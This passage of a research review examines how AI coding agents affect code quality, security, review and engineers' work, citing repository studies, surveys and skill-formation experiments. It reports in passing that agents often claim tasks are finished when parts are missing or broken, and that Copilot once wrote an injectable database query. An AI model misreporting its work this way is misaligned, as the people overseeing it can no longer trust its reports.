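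## Public repositories: defects, duplication and maintenance cost

Company records show how much code engineers produce and how long reviews take, but outsiders can rarely read the code. Anyone can download a public project's full history, run the same checks on every version and trace what happened to each line. However, it is hard to tell which lines came from AI.

### How researchers identify AI-written code

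Coding tools leave several kinds of trace. Some agents work through their own GitHub account, which appears as the author. Others add a line to the commit message that names the tool as co-author. Many projects contain a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, in which engineers write standing instructions for the tool.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for all of these traces. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025, but searching for its account alone found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

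Counting pull requests gives different results from counting commits. AIDev, the largest collection of agents' pull requests, has 814,522 from Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code, whereas Khosravani and Mockus found just 843 commits by Codex. Projects often *squash* a Codex pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and erases the agent's label. The mix of work also differs. For Devin, which can be identified in both pull requests and commits, new features made up 45% of the pull requests with a recognisable type but only 21% of the commits.

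A configuration file shows that someone set up a tool, but not that anyone used it. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that 72% of 2,853 repositories with such files also had commits with an AI label. Engineers in the other 28% may have used the tool without leaving a label, or hardly used it at all.

Labels can also be wrong. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent alone had made the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person in 22%, and a person alone in 6%. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of AIDev's 6,618 supposedly human pull requests because they came from bots or AI agents. Unlabelled AI code also counts as human. These errors mostly make agent and human code look more alike than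 they are.

### AIDev and acceptance rates

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. The dataset also includes comments, reviews and individual commits for 33,596 of these pull requests, all in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark).

Many studies use this dataset, but it is already dated. It consists mostly (87%) of pull requests from Codex, which OpenAI had released only 11 weeks before data collection ended. According to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, about 18 times the number in the whole dataset.

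Maintainers, the people who run a project, accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones. In the 256 established projects that Rahman and colleagues selected from AIDev, maintainers merged 50% of 4,563 agent pull requests and 76% of 3,132 human ones. Rates vary widely between samples. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Miku Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged 84% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, still a lower rate than for human pull requests by the same developers.

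Poor code is only one reason for the gap. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manual analysis in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failed builds or tests. Having an agent attempt a change takes little effort, so people probably submit more pull requests that they don't mind having rejected.

### Speed and complexity after adoption

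The Cursor study by He and colleagues compares whole projects, so it doesn't require identifying who wrote each line. They matched 806 repositories that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar repositories that had not. They then compared the two groups month by month using staggered difference-in-differences.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began receiving pull requests from agents, mostly in mid-2025. It separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor from 117 that already used one. Both studies measured quality with SonarQube, a *static analysis* tool, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. Its complexity score rises with each loop, condition and level of nesting.

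| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

Figures with an asterisk are not statistically significant.

Cursor's effect on speed was brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month. After two months, neither commits nor lines added were clearly above what He and colleagues would have expected without Cursor, but warnings and code complexity stayed high.

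SonarQube adds up complexity across the whole project, so the total grows as the project does. The 42% increase therefore does not mean that each function became 42% harder to read. In a second analysis, He and colleagues modelled how code size, speed and quality affected each other over time. Code size explained most of the increase in warnings, and Cursor had no significant separate effect on them, though Cursor still raised complexity by about 9%.

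The second analysis also suggests that complex code slows later work, but not enough to explain why the gain disappeared. Complexity rose by 42%, and it would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel out Cursor's benefit. He and colleagues suspect that many developers stopped using the tool. Speed did remain higher in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration, but those are by definition months when someone was working on the project.

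Agarwal and colleagues' result for projects with an earlier AI editor is the weakest in the table. They had only 73 comparison projects for this group, and the group's complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused the whole increase. These projects also showed no speed gain, while Microsoft did, though its engineers already had AI in their editors too. Newer agents or the company setting may explain the difference.

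### Problems in individual commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on each file just before and just after an AI-labelled commit. They covered 302,579 commits by five assistants in 6,299 repositories, up to March 2026.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Those commits introduced 17.5 problems on average, for a total of 484,366. Of these, 89% were *code smells*, patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as an error handler that ignores every error. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced more correctness problems than they fixed, most often by using a variable that the code never defines.

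Nearly 23% of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21%) and more than nine months old (23%), which suggests that most problems that disappear do so early, while the rest tend to stay. But Liu and colleagues also scanned branches outside the main code, so a problem that a reviewer caught before merging would count as having disappeared.

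They did not compare AI commits with human ones, because they could not be sure which commits people had written without AI. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, counted 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one in a sample of 470 pull requests. The company benefits if customers think AI code needs more review, and the number of issues per pull request also depends on its length. In a small sample that Khosravani and Mockus examined, commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. A similar difference in length could explain CodeRabbit's entire gap even if AI and human code had the same number of issues per line.

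None of this directly measures the time that later engineers lose. The controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues did measure it and found no sign of a large loss, though the codebase was small.

### Duplicate functions and friendly reviewers

The online shop may already have a leap-year function under another name. If an agent writes a second one, both may work, but an engineer who later corrects one can easily miss the other. SonarQube probably wouldn't flag the duplicate, because it looks for long runs of matching code and the two functions may be written differently.

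Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to detect such cases. They used a language model to turn each function into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents what the function does. Each pull request's redundancy score is the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function already in the project:

score = max cos(v(f), v(g))

Here f is a new function, g is an existing one, and v(f) and v(g) are their vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vectors, cos, is 1 when they point the same way. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people across 617 pull requests in a single project, crewAI.

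This is weaker evidence of duplication than it seems. A pull request that adds no functions can't duplicate one, and one that adds many is more likely to include a close match. If pull requests without new functions count as zero and all others score 0.6, people who add functions in 25% of their pull requests would average 0.15, and agents that add them in 48% would average 0.29. The agents' average would be nearly twice as high even though their functions were no more repetitive.

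Huang and colleagues also used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on a larger set of Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work showed less anger and disgust than comments on people's work, and were more often neutral or joyful. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less alert to duplication, but they did not test whether reviewers were friendlier about pull requests that contained more of it. A simpler explanation for the neutral tone is that some comments are instructions to an AI tool, and a command to fix a failed test expresses little emotion. Duma and colleagues found that such instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 2% on human pull requests.

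### Pull requests without a recorded review

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in popular AIDev projects. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation.

The 61% figure includes pull requests that maintainers rejected or ignored, so it is not the share of agents' work that projects merged without human review. Duma and colleagues also treated silent approvals as no review. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number in AIDev's table of general discussion. The dataset stores approvals and comments on specific lines separately, so a pull request on which people commented only line by line may also have counted as unreviewed.

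The choice of projects matters even more. The table separates projects with both agent and human pull requests in AIDev from those with only agent pull requests there.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Visible human participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, in projects with agent data only | 23,980 | 74% | 10% |
| By agents, in projects with both | 9,616 | 29% | 30% |
| By people, in projects with both | 5,574 | 35% | 31% |

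Within the same projects, agents' pull requests are slightly more likely than human ones to get a recorded review, and people take part in the reviews about equally often. Across all pull requests, 61% of agents' go unreviewed, against 35% of human ones, but this gap is due more to which projects use agents than to how maintainers treat agents' code.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites Faros AI's finding that organisations merged 31% more pull requests without any review when they used AI most than when they used it least. Public records may become less useful for answering this question. Zed, which makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for its tool Delta, whose developers review changes in conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta.

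### Security

A study of the original Copilot by Hammond Pearce and colleagues is often quoted for its finding that about 40% of AI-generated code in security-sensitive settings contains serious vulnerabilities. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which a security mistake was likely. That version of Copilot could only complete code, while current agents can also run security scanners and fix the vulnerabilities they find.

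In a more recent study of real projects, Liu and colleagues found possible security problems in 1.7% of all AI commits. About half of the commits they tracked were less than three months old, so their results include much work from late 2025 and early 2026. The drop from 40% to 1.7% does not measure how much safer the tools became, because most ordinary commits have little to do with security.

A security warning does not always indicate a vulnerability. One rule, which produced 38% of the security warnings, flags file paths built from variable values, but these are dangerous only if an attacker can control the values. Other cases were more serious. In a Microsoft project, Copilot inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker read or change the data. The maintainer removed the code several weeks later.

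AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Human commits might do the same, since new features add code that can contain problems. Liu and colleagues combined all versions of each tool, so their results can't show whether newer models write safer code. Testing this would require giving old and new models the same tasks and checking whether the resulting flaws can be exploited.

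### How task choice can reverse a result

Khosravani and Mockus found that engineers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. This fits the stable revert rates at the company followed for 28 months. The lower rate for Claude Code could mean that it makes fewer serious mistakes, or that engineers give it safer work. The invented figures below show how the second explanation could produce a similar result.

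| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easy changes that engineers revert | 1.5% | 1% |
| Hard changes that engineers revert | 6% | 4% |
| Share of changes that are easy | 90% | 50% |
| All changes that engineers revert | 1.95% | 2.5% |

Here the agent does worse on both easy and hard changes but has a lower overall revert rate because it does mostly easy ones. Selection can also hide an agent's advantage, for example if engineers give agents the repairs nobody wants in the oldest code.

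Engineers give different tools different work. In the data from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), fixes make up about 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's, so even a comparison between two agents partly reflects differences in their tasks.

Rahman and colleagues tried to adjust for this when they studied how long merged code lasts. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests until the end of 2025. With each pull request weighted equally, later commits had changed or deleted 28% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a person's to change at any given time. The difference fell to 13% when they compared only pull requests of the same type, such as fixes with fixes. Task type therefore explains little of the difference, but it is a crude measure of difficulty, since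 a "fix" can mean a spelling correction or a week of diagnosis.

Review creates another kind of selection. Maintainers merged only half of the agents' pull requests but three-quarters of the human ones, so the agents' code had passed a stricter filter before anyone measured how long it lasted. The result is therefore good evidence that projects don't soon throw away the agent code they accept, but weaker evidence about the quality of what agents submit. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when Rahman and colleagues gave every line equal weight, which lets a few enormous pull requests dominate.

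### Why quality measures disagree

Static warnings depend on which patterns a tool lists as suspicious, reverts depend on an engineer deciding to undo a change, and bug reports depend on someone noticing a failure and reporting it. The table shows how different flaws in an agent's fix for the online shop's delivery dates might affect these measures.

| Flaw | Static warning | Revert | Bug report |
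|---|---|---|---|
| An unused variable | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| An error handler that hides every failure | Yes | Unlikely | Perhaps months later |
| A second leap-year function in different words | Unlikely | Unlikely | If someone later corrects only one |
| Deliveries accepted on a day the warehouse is closed | No | Likely | Likely |

An increase in warnings among Cursor's adopters can therefore be consistent with fewer reverts of Claude Code's commits and with Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant change in bug reports per developer. The measures also differ in timing. A warning appears as soon as someone runs the tool, while a bug may go unreported until a customer does something unusual. A project with few users may never receive a bug report, even if its code is bad.

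## What engineers report about routine and creative work

Engineers who hand boilerplate, tests and simple fixes to an agent gain time, which they might spend on design and diagnosis or on checking what the agent wrote. Data about the code, such as warnings and reverts, can't show whether their jobs have become more interesting. Most of the evidence on how their work has changed comes from asking them, though a few companies also have records of how people spend their time.

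### Where the working week goes

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, examined how developers on GitHub divided their activity between coding and project management. It found that access to Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, moved them towards coding. The study predates coding agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its categories also don't separate routine from creative work, since coding includes both boilerplate and the design of a difficult function, and project management includes both tidying a list of issues and deciding what to build.

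Engineers spend only about 14% of their time writing code, according to Microsoft research cited by DX (2026), a company that measures developer productivity. In a 40-hour week that is about 5.6 hours, so an agent that wrote every line instantly would free less than one working day. Any larger saving has to come from the rest of the week, which includes testing, documentation and review.

Developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time, or a little under three hours a week, reviewing code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) takes this figure from a Microsoft study of developers' ideal and actual working weeks, which Houck worked on. If a reviewer starts there and the number of pull requests per reviewer grows by a factor of 2.1, as it did at the company that He and colleagues followed for 28 months, reading each one with the same care would take almost six hours, or 15%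 of the week. Reviewers at that company instead approved more changes without comment.

Chen and Stratton found that labour shifted from coding to review across hundreds of firms after agents arrived. Going by their percentages, this freed time for other work only where review had previously taken less than about a third of the combined time spent on coding and review. Where review had taken 20%, for example, the combined time fell by about 10%.

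Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce, and reports that employees are turning to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. Time in meetings rose by 20% for the median employee and by 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone, although the company was also growing fast, which tends to create meetings.

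Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), based on an article in the Guardian, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, which would be a much bigger change than 22% of sessions. For someone who spends half the day in sessions with Claude, 22% of sessions is only about 11% of the day. The same article quotes outside researchers who questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock market listing. But the finding that agents spend most of their time waiting for people does not obviously make them look good.

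### A lighter workload and demanding supervision

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept about a third of the 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and suspiciously fast responses. About half the respondents used agents daily, and most used Claude Code.

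About 64% of respondents most often used agents to offload tedious or repetitive work, and half hoped that agents would make development less mentally demanding. 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 72% said tasks took less mental effort, and 72% found coding more enjoyable.

But 63% of respondents also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Reviewing and making sense of code that they had not written themselves came first, at 59%. Keeping track of what had changed in different files, sessions or agents followed at 58%, and 57% gave the same rating to working without knowing whether the output was right and nothing was missing. Some of this comes from agents' mistakes, since 41% often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

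Half of the respondents reported both a lighter workload and at least five very demanding supervision activities. These percentages imply that roughly 60% of the people with a lighter workload found most supervision activities very demanding, compared with about three-quarters of the others, who numbered only around 35. A lighter workload therefore gave people little protection from demanding supervision. This is possible because one question measures how much work people have and the other measures how demanding supervision is. For example, reading an agent's leap-year fix may take ten minutes instead of the hour needed to write it, but still require constant attention.

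About a quarter of respondents found coding more enjoyable with agents but their work as a whole less satisfying. Engineers can apparently enjoy getting things done quickly and still miss having made them. One respondent described "the psychological shift from actively writing code to mostly reviewing and editing code", and said it changed how tired they felt over a long week. Wu and colleagues tested how supervision demands and agents' mistakes related to people's views of their work. They found significant correlations in 73 of 88 comparisons involving reduced satisfaction, self-doubt, worry about jobs and pressure to keep up, but in only five of 88 involving enjoyment and a sense of ownership.

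The correlations were mostly modest. For example, engineers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to be less satisfied, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation also doesn't show which came first. Supervising agents may make engineers unhappy with their work, or engineers who already dislike their work may find supervision harder.

About half of respondents chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 59% did so when the task would be faster or easier to do by hand. The work engineers keep for themselves therefore includes both interesting work and tasks too small to be worth explaining to an agent.

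### Prototypes, postponed work and the cost of tokens

An agent's work doesn't always end in a commit. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared the tokens that 404 engineers at JetBrains used with the commits they made over five weeks in the summer of 2026. They wanted to know whether companies can judge engineers by their token spending, as some have tried to do. Salesforce, for instance, set minimum monthly spending targets.

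They compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks, using the model

expected tokens = exp(c + d·log(commits) + t)

where c is the engineer's usual level and t is whatever affected everyone that week, such as the release of a new model. If spending rose in proportion to commits, d would be 1. It was 0.26, so a week with twice as many commits used only about 20% more tokens (2 to the power 0.26 is 1.20). Looked at the other way round, a week with twice the tokens had about 10% more commits.

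Up to about two-fifths of the tokens did not vary with the number of commits. This is an upper limit because it includes the baseline tokens needed to use an agent and those related to code that people then wrote by hand. Only 4% of tokens fell in weeks without any commits. Token records also can't distinguish a prototype that changed someone's mind about a design from an hour of wasted prompting.

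In an anonymous survey of 412 JetBrains employees, technical staff reported using a coding agent for coding in 63% of their evaluations and for other tasks in 89%. The other tasks included analysing data (52%), brainstorming (49%), research (44%) and planning (39%). These tasks require more judgement than the boilerplate that engineers originally hoped to hand over.

Some respondents described work they had done only because they had an agent. Of 44 such descriptions, 36% concerned an unfamiliar codebase, language or area, 25% concerned tasks they would otherwise have postponed or given to someone else, 23% concerned prototypes and experiments, and 20% concerned internal tools. Some descriptions fit more than one group. Only one person said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

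This is the best evidence here that agents make it easier for engineers to experiment, but it is weaker evidence that the experiments are valuable. When JetBrains asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, employees in 59% of evaluations named experiments and learning that had not yet brought any tangible benefit. Some employees may also have been testing JetBrains' own AI tools.

Anthropic (2025) found a similar expansion in a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, 53 of whom it also interviewed. The survey took place in August 2025, when Anthropic's models were much weaker. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This work included exploratory research and nice-to-have dashboards, but also documentation, tests and small repairs that people normally put off. So some of the time that AI saves on routine work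 goes into more routine work, which may still be useful.

### Tired brains and other people's documents

In the JetBrains survey, 51% of technical staff who used agents said agents lowered their cognitive load (how much they had to hold in mind and think about), while 31% said agents raised it. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.11) with the number of hours people thought they had saved. One respondent said, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

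A possible explanation is that routine work used to give engineers some rest. An engineer who spends an hour on a difficult design and then half an hour typing standard code gets a break from making decisions. If an agent does the typing, the next difficult decision comes sooner. Every task could then become easier while the day became more tiring, though nobody in the survey was asked about this directly.

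Some of the burden also falls on people who did not choose to use AI for the task. Of the 299 employees who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. They may have been wrong about some of this material and missed other cases. Team leads were more likely than other staff to handle it (73% against 50%), but did not report more benefit from AI.

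People in the same survey reported much larger savings, a median of ten hours in the past week from using a coding agent. If both figures were accurate, colleagues' AI material would cancel out only a small part of the gain. But ten hours is nearly twice the time that engineers spend writing code in a week, based on the 14% figure. Some of the difference could come from using agents for analysis and research. People who used the agent only for coding reported a median saving of three hours, compared with ten for those who also used it for two or more other kinds of work.

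Reported time savings also become a worse measure of free time as people use agents for more work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an engineer at the online shop spends two hours with an agent on a prototype that would have taken 12 hours by hand. The engineer could reasonably report saving ten hours. But nobody would have built the prototype without the agent, so the engineer's week contains two more hours of work instead of ten fewer.

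### What engineers can judge about their own work

Engineers are the best source on whether they enjoy their work and whether it tires them. They can also describe fairly well what they used an agent for last week. They are much worse at estimating how that week would have gone without AI, as METR's first trial showed when developers' sense of their own speed differed from their measured speed. An answer such as "27% of this work would not have been done" depends entirely on that kind of estimate.

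The wording of the question matters too. Wu and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that agents reduced the mental effort of tasks, and 72% did. JetBrains let people say whether their cognitive load was higher or lower, and 51% said it was lower. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, which may explain part of the gap. The surveys also had different kinds of respondents, and the effort of a single task is different from the load of a whole job, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

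Surveys of current users also leave out people who tried the tools and stopped. If 100 engineers try an agent, 20 dislike it and stop, and 72% of the other 80 say it makes coding more enjoyable, only about 58 of the original 100 enjoy coding more. Nearly all professional developers now use AI in some form, so this problem is probably smaller than it was in 2023. But more of the people who dislike agents may now be using them because their employers expect it. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents complained that the AI created more work than it saved and that the team was "very pressured to use it".

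### Who decides how to use the saved time

Even if an agent saves an engineer time, the engineer may not get to choose how to use it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies, from law firms and manufacturers to technology start-ups. The companies laid off few people because of AI but hired fewer, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it.

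*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave people more rest. One executive discovered that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

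If employers turn most of the savings into higher output, automating routine work will mainly produce more work, some of it creative and some not. These percentages should not be applied to companies in general. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not as a representative sample, and that all of them were its customers. Anthropic also sells mostly to employers, so the finding that AI raises output could serve as marketing. The finding that employees received a small share of the benefits is harder to explain that way.

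The interviews also include cases of people whose use of AI made more work for their colleagues. According to Huxiu, some heavy users sent seven-page AI-written instructions to the IT department or had Claude email the whole company. Such a message takes seconds to write, but the recipient can need more than ten minutes to work out what it means. JetBrains employees reported similar problems with colleagues' AI-generated material, although Anthropic's examples come from many kinds of office work, not just engineering.

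Some of the companies' new programmers were not software engineers. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, made a program to monitor filtration rates, and a former airport operations manager made one to track vehicles. Their expertise helped them see what was needed, and the agent did the programming. But somebody has to maintain these programs. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard the same way, but dropped the idea after working out what it would involve.

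These people added programming to their existing work, which is different from an agent doing the design work of a mechanical, civil or chip engineer. The results for software engineers may not apply to those fields. A software engineer can run a test in seconds and revert a bad change the same afternoon. A mistake in a bridge or a finished chip is much harder to undo, and a faulty program in an industrial control system can damage machinery before anyone can revert it. Engineers in those fields may need to spend more of their saved time on checking.

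### When routine work disappears and when checking replaces it

A hopeful reading of these reports is that AI removes the dull parts of the job and leaves engineers free to design, explore and solve problems. Another is that AI mostly replaces writing code with checking it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects the second reading to cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied automation in safety-critical systems since the early 1980s. One of the field's main ideas is that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing the amount.

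Both can be true of the same tool. The table shows an invented 40-hour week in which an agent cuts the time an engineer spends writing code from six hours to two.

| Hours per week | Before | Little to check | Much to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking the agent's code | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reviewing colleagues' code | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Design and diagnosis | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Everything else | 23 | 23 | 23 |

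The engineer gains three hours for design and diagnosis when there is little to check, but loses two when there is a lot, even though the agent is just as fast. In the last column, half of the additional checking is of work by colleagues who also have agents, so an engineer can't avoid that half by choosing tasks carefully.

In Anthropic's 2025 survey, respondents said that, on average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. They preferred to delegate tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to verify, and usually kept high-level design for themselves. But a few spent much more time on tasks with Claude than they would have without it, mainly because they had to clean up its code or work to understand it.

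Unfamiliar code can make agents more useful or harder to supervise. JetBrains employees often said that help with work in an unfamiliar area was one of the main benefits of agents, whereas Wu and colleagues' respondents found understanding code they had not written the most demanding part of supervision. An engineer who asks an agent to build a small prototype in a new language may only need to see whether it runs, but unfamiliarity becomes a problem if the same engineer has to approve a change to a payment system in that language.

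Seniority probably matters because experienced engineers do more of the checking for other people. This fits the higher share of JetBrains team leads who handle colleagues' AI material and the rule at some firms that a senior engineer must approve AI-generated changes. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior might suggest, and only someone with experience would have noticed the danger. But senior developers are also more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code, so they may gain the most from the tools while also doing more of the checking.

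Individual habits seem to matter even more than the type of task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from working under close supervision to working alone. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Token use at JetBrains also varied widely between engineers, with the one at the 90th percentile using 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. Two engineers on the same team could therefore accurately give opposite accounts of how AI has changed their work.

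The work that engineers delegate is also changing. In the six months before Anthropic's 2025 survey, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of its employees' use of Claude Code, although many said they kept design for themselves. A year later, 34% of Wu and colleagues' respondents gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing. If agents keep taking on more of the design, engineers may have less creative work to do with the time they save on routine work.

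## Over-reliance: skill, understanding and attention

*Over-reliance* means checking a tool's output less than its error rate and the harm an error could do warrant. Suppose an agent changes the online shop's delivery-date function and breaks the gift vouchers, which rely on the same function. A colleague reviews and approves the change. Perhaps this colleague never learned to trace which other code depends on a function, or lost the habit after years of leaving that to agents. Perhaps the colleague has the skill but doesn't know how the vouchers work, because an agent wrote that code and nobody on the team studied it. Or perhaps the colleague has both the skill and the knowledge but only glances at the change, because the agent's last fifty changes were fine.

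Engineers can miss the same fault because they lack skill, understanding or attention, but each gap needs a different remedy. A debugging course won't help an engineer who has stopped checking the code, and close attention is of limited use without knowing what the code should do.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry is much older than coding agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed to monitor and to step in when something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks. Operators take over when the process is already going wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice because the computer does the ordinary work.

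Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people develop this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. The automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run the process by hand.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

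Code review is easier than operating a plant in one important respect, because a reviewer has time to run the code or ask a colleague, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act. But the arguments about lost practice and rare faults still apply. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

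### Learning a library with and without AI

The most informative experiment on skill is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The researchers randomly gave 26 of them access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct solutions to the study's two tasks. All participants could search the web.

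Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ticked while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, without AI, they took a 14-question quiz on finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's main ideas.

Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. (Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which is 15 percentage points, not 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, so those without AI had more practice at fixing them. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

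Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
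| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 86% figure comes from two people. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it did not notably change scores, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who understood more from the start may have asked better questions.

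The experiment also gave participants little reason to learn. They were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as they could, and an engineer who would need Trio again the next week might have taken more care. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since agents require even less from the user, but the study tested only a chat assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding tools, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain a result that counts against a common use of those tools.

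The participants were mostly experienced programmers learning something new. The results show that AI can stop a skill from forming, even in people who already program well, but they don't show that an existing skill fades.

### Whether the loss lasts

A quiz taken straight after a task could miss later learning or measure a difference that soon disappears. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports quiz results from immediately after the programming tasks and from 48 hours later. The 29 students who used AI scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for the 26 who didn't. They did worse on the quiz, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. By then, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line of their code, compared with 4% of the others.

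The effect also appears outside programming. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who struggle are more likely to ask, which could explain this result, but Wu, Belem and Fu estimated initial ability separately and still found that those who reasoned more on their own improved more.

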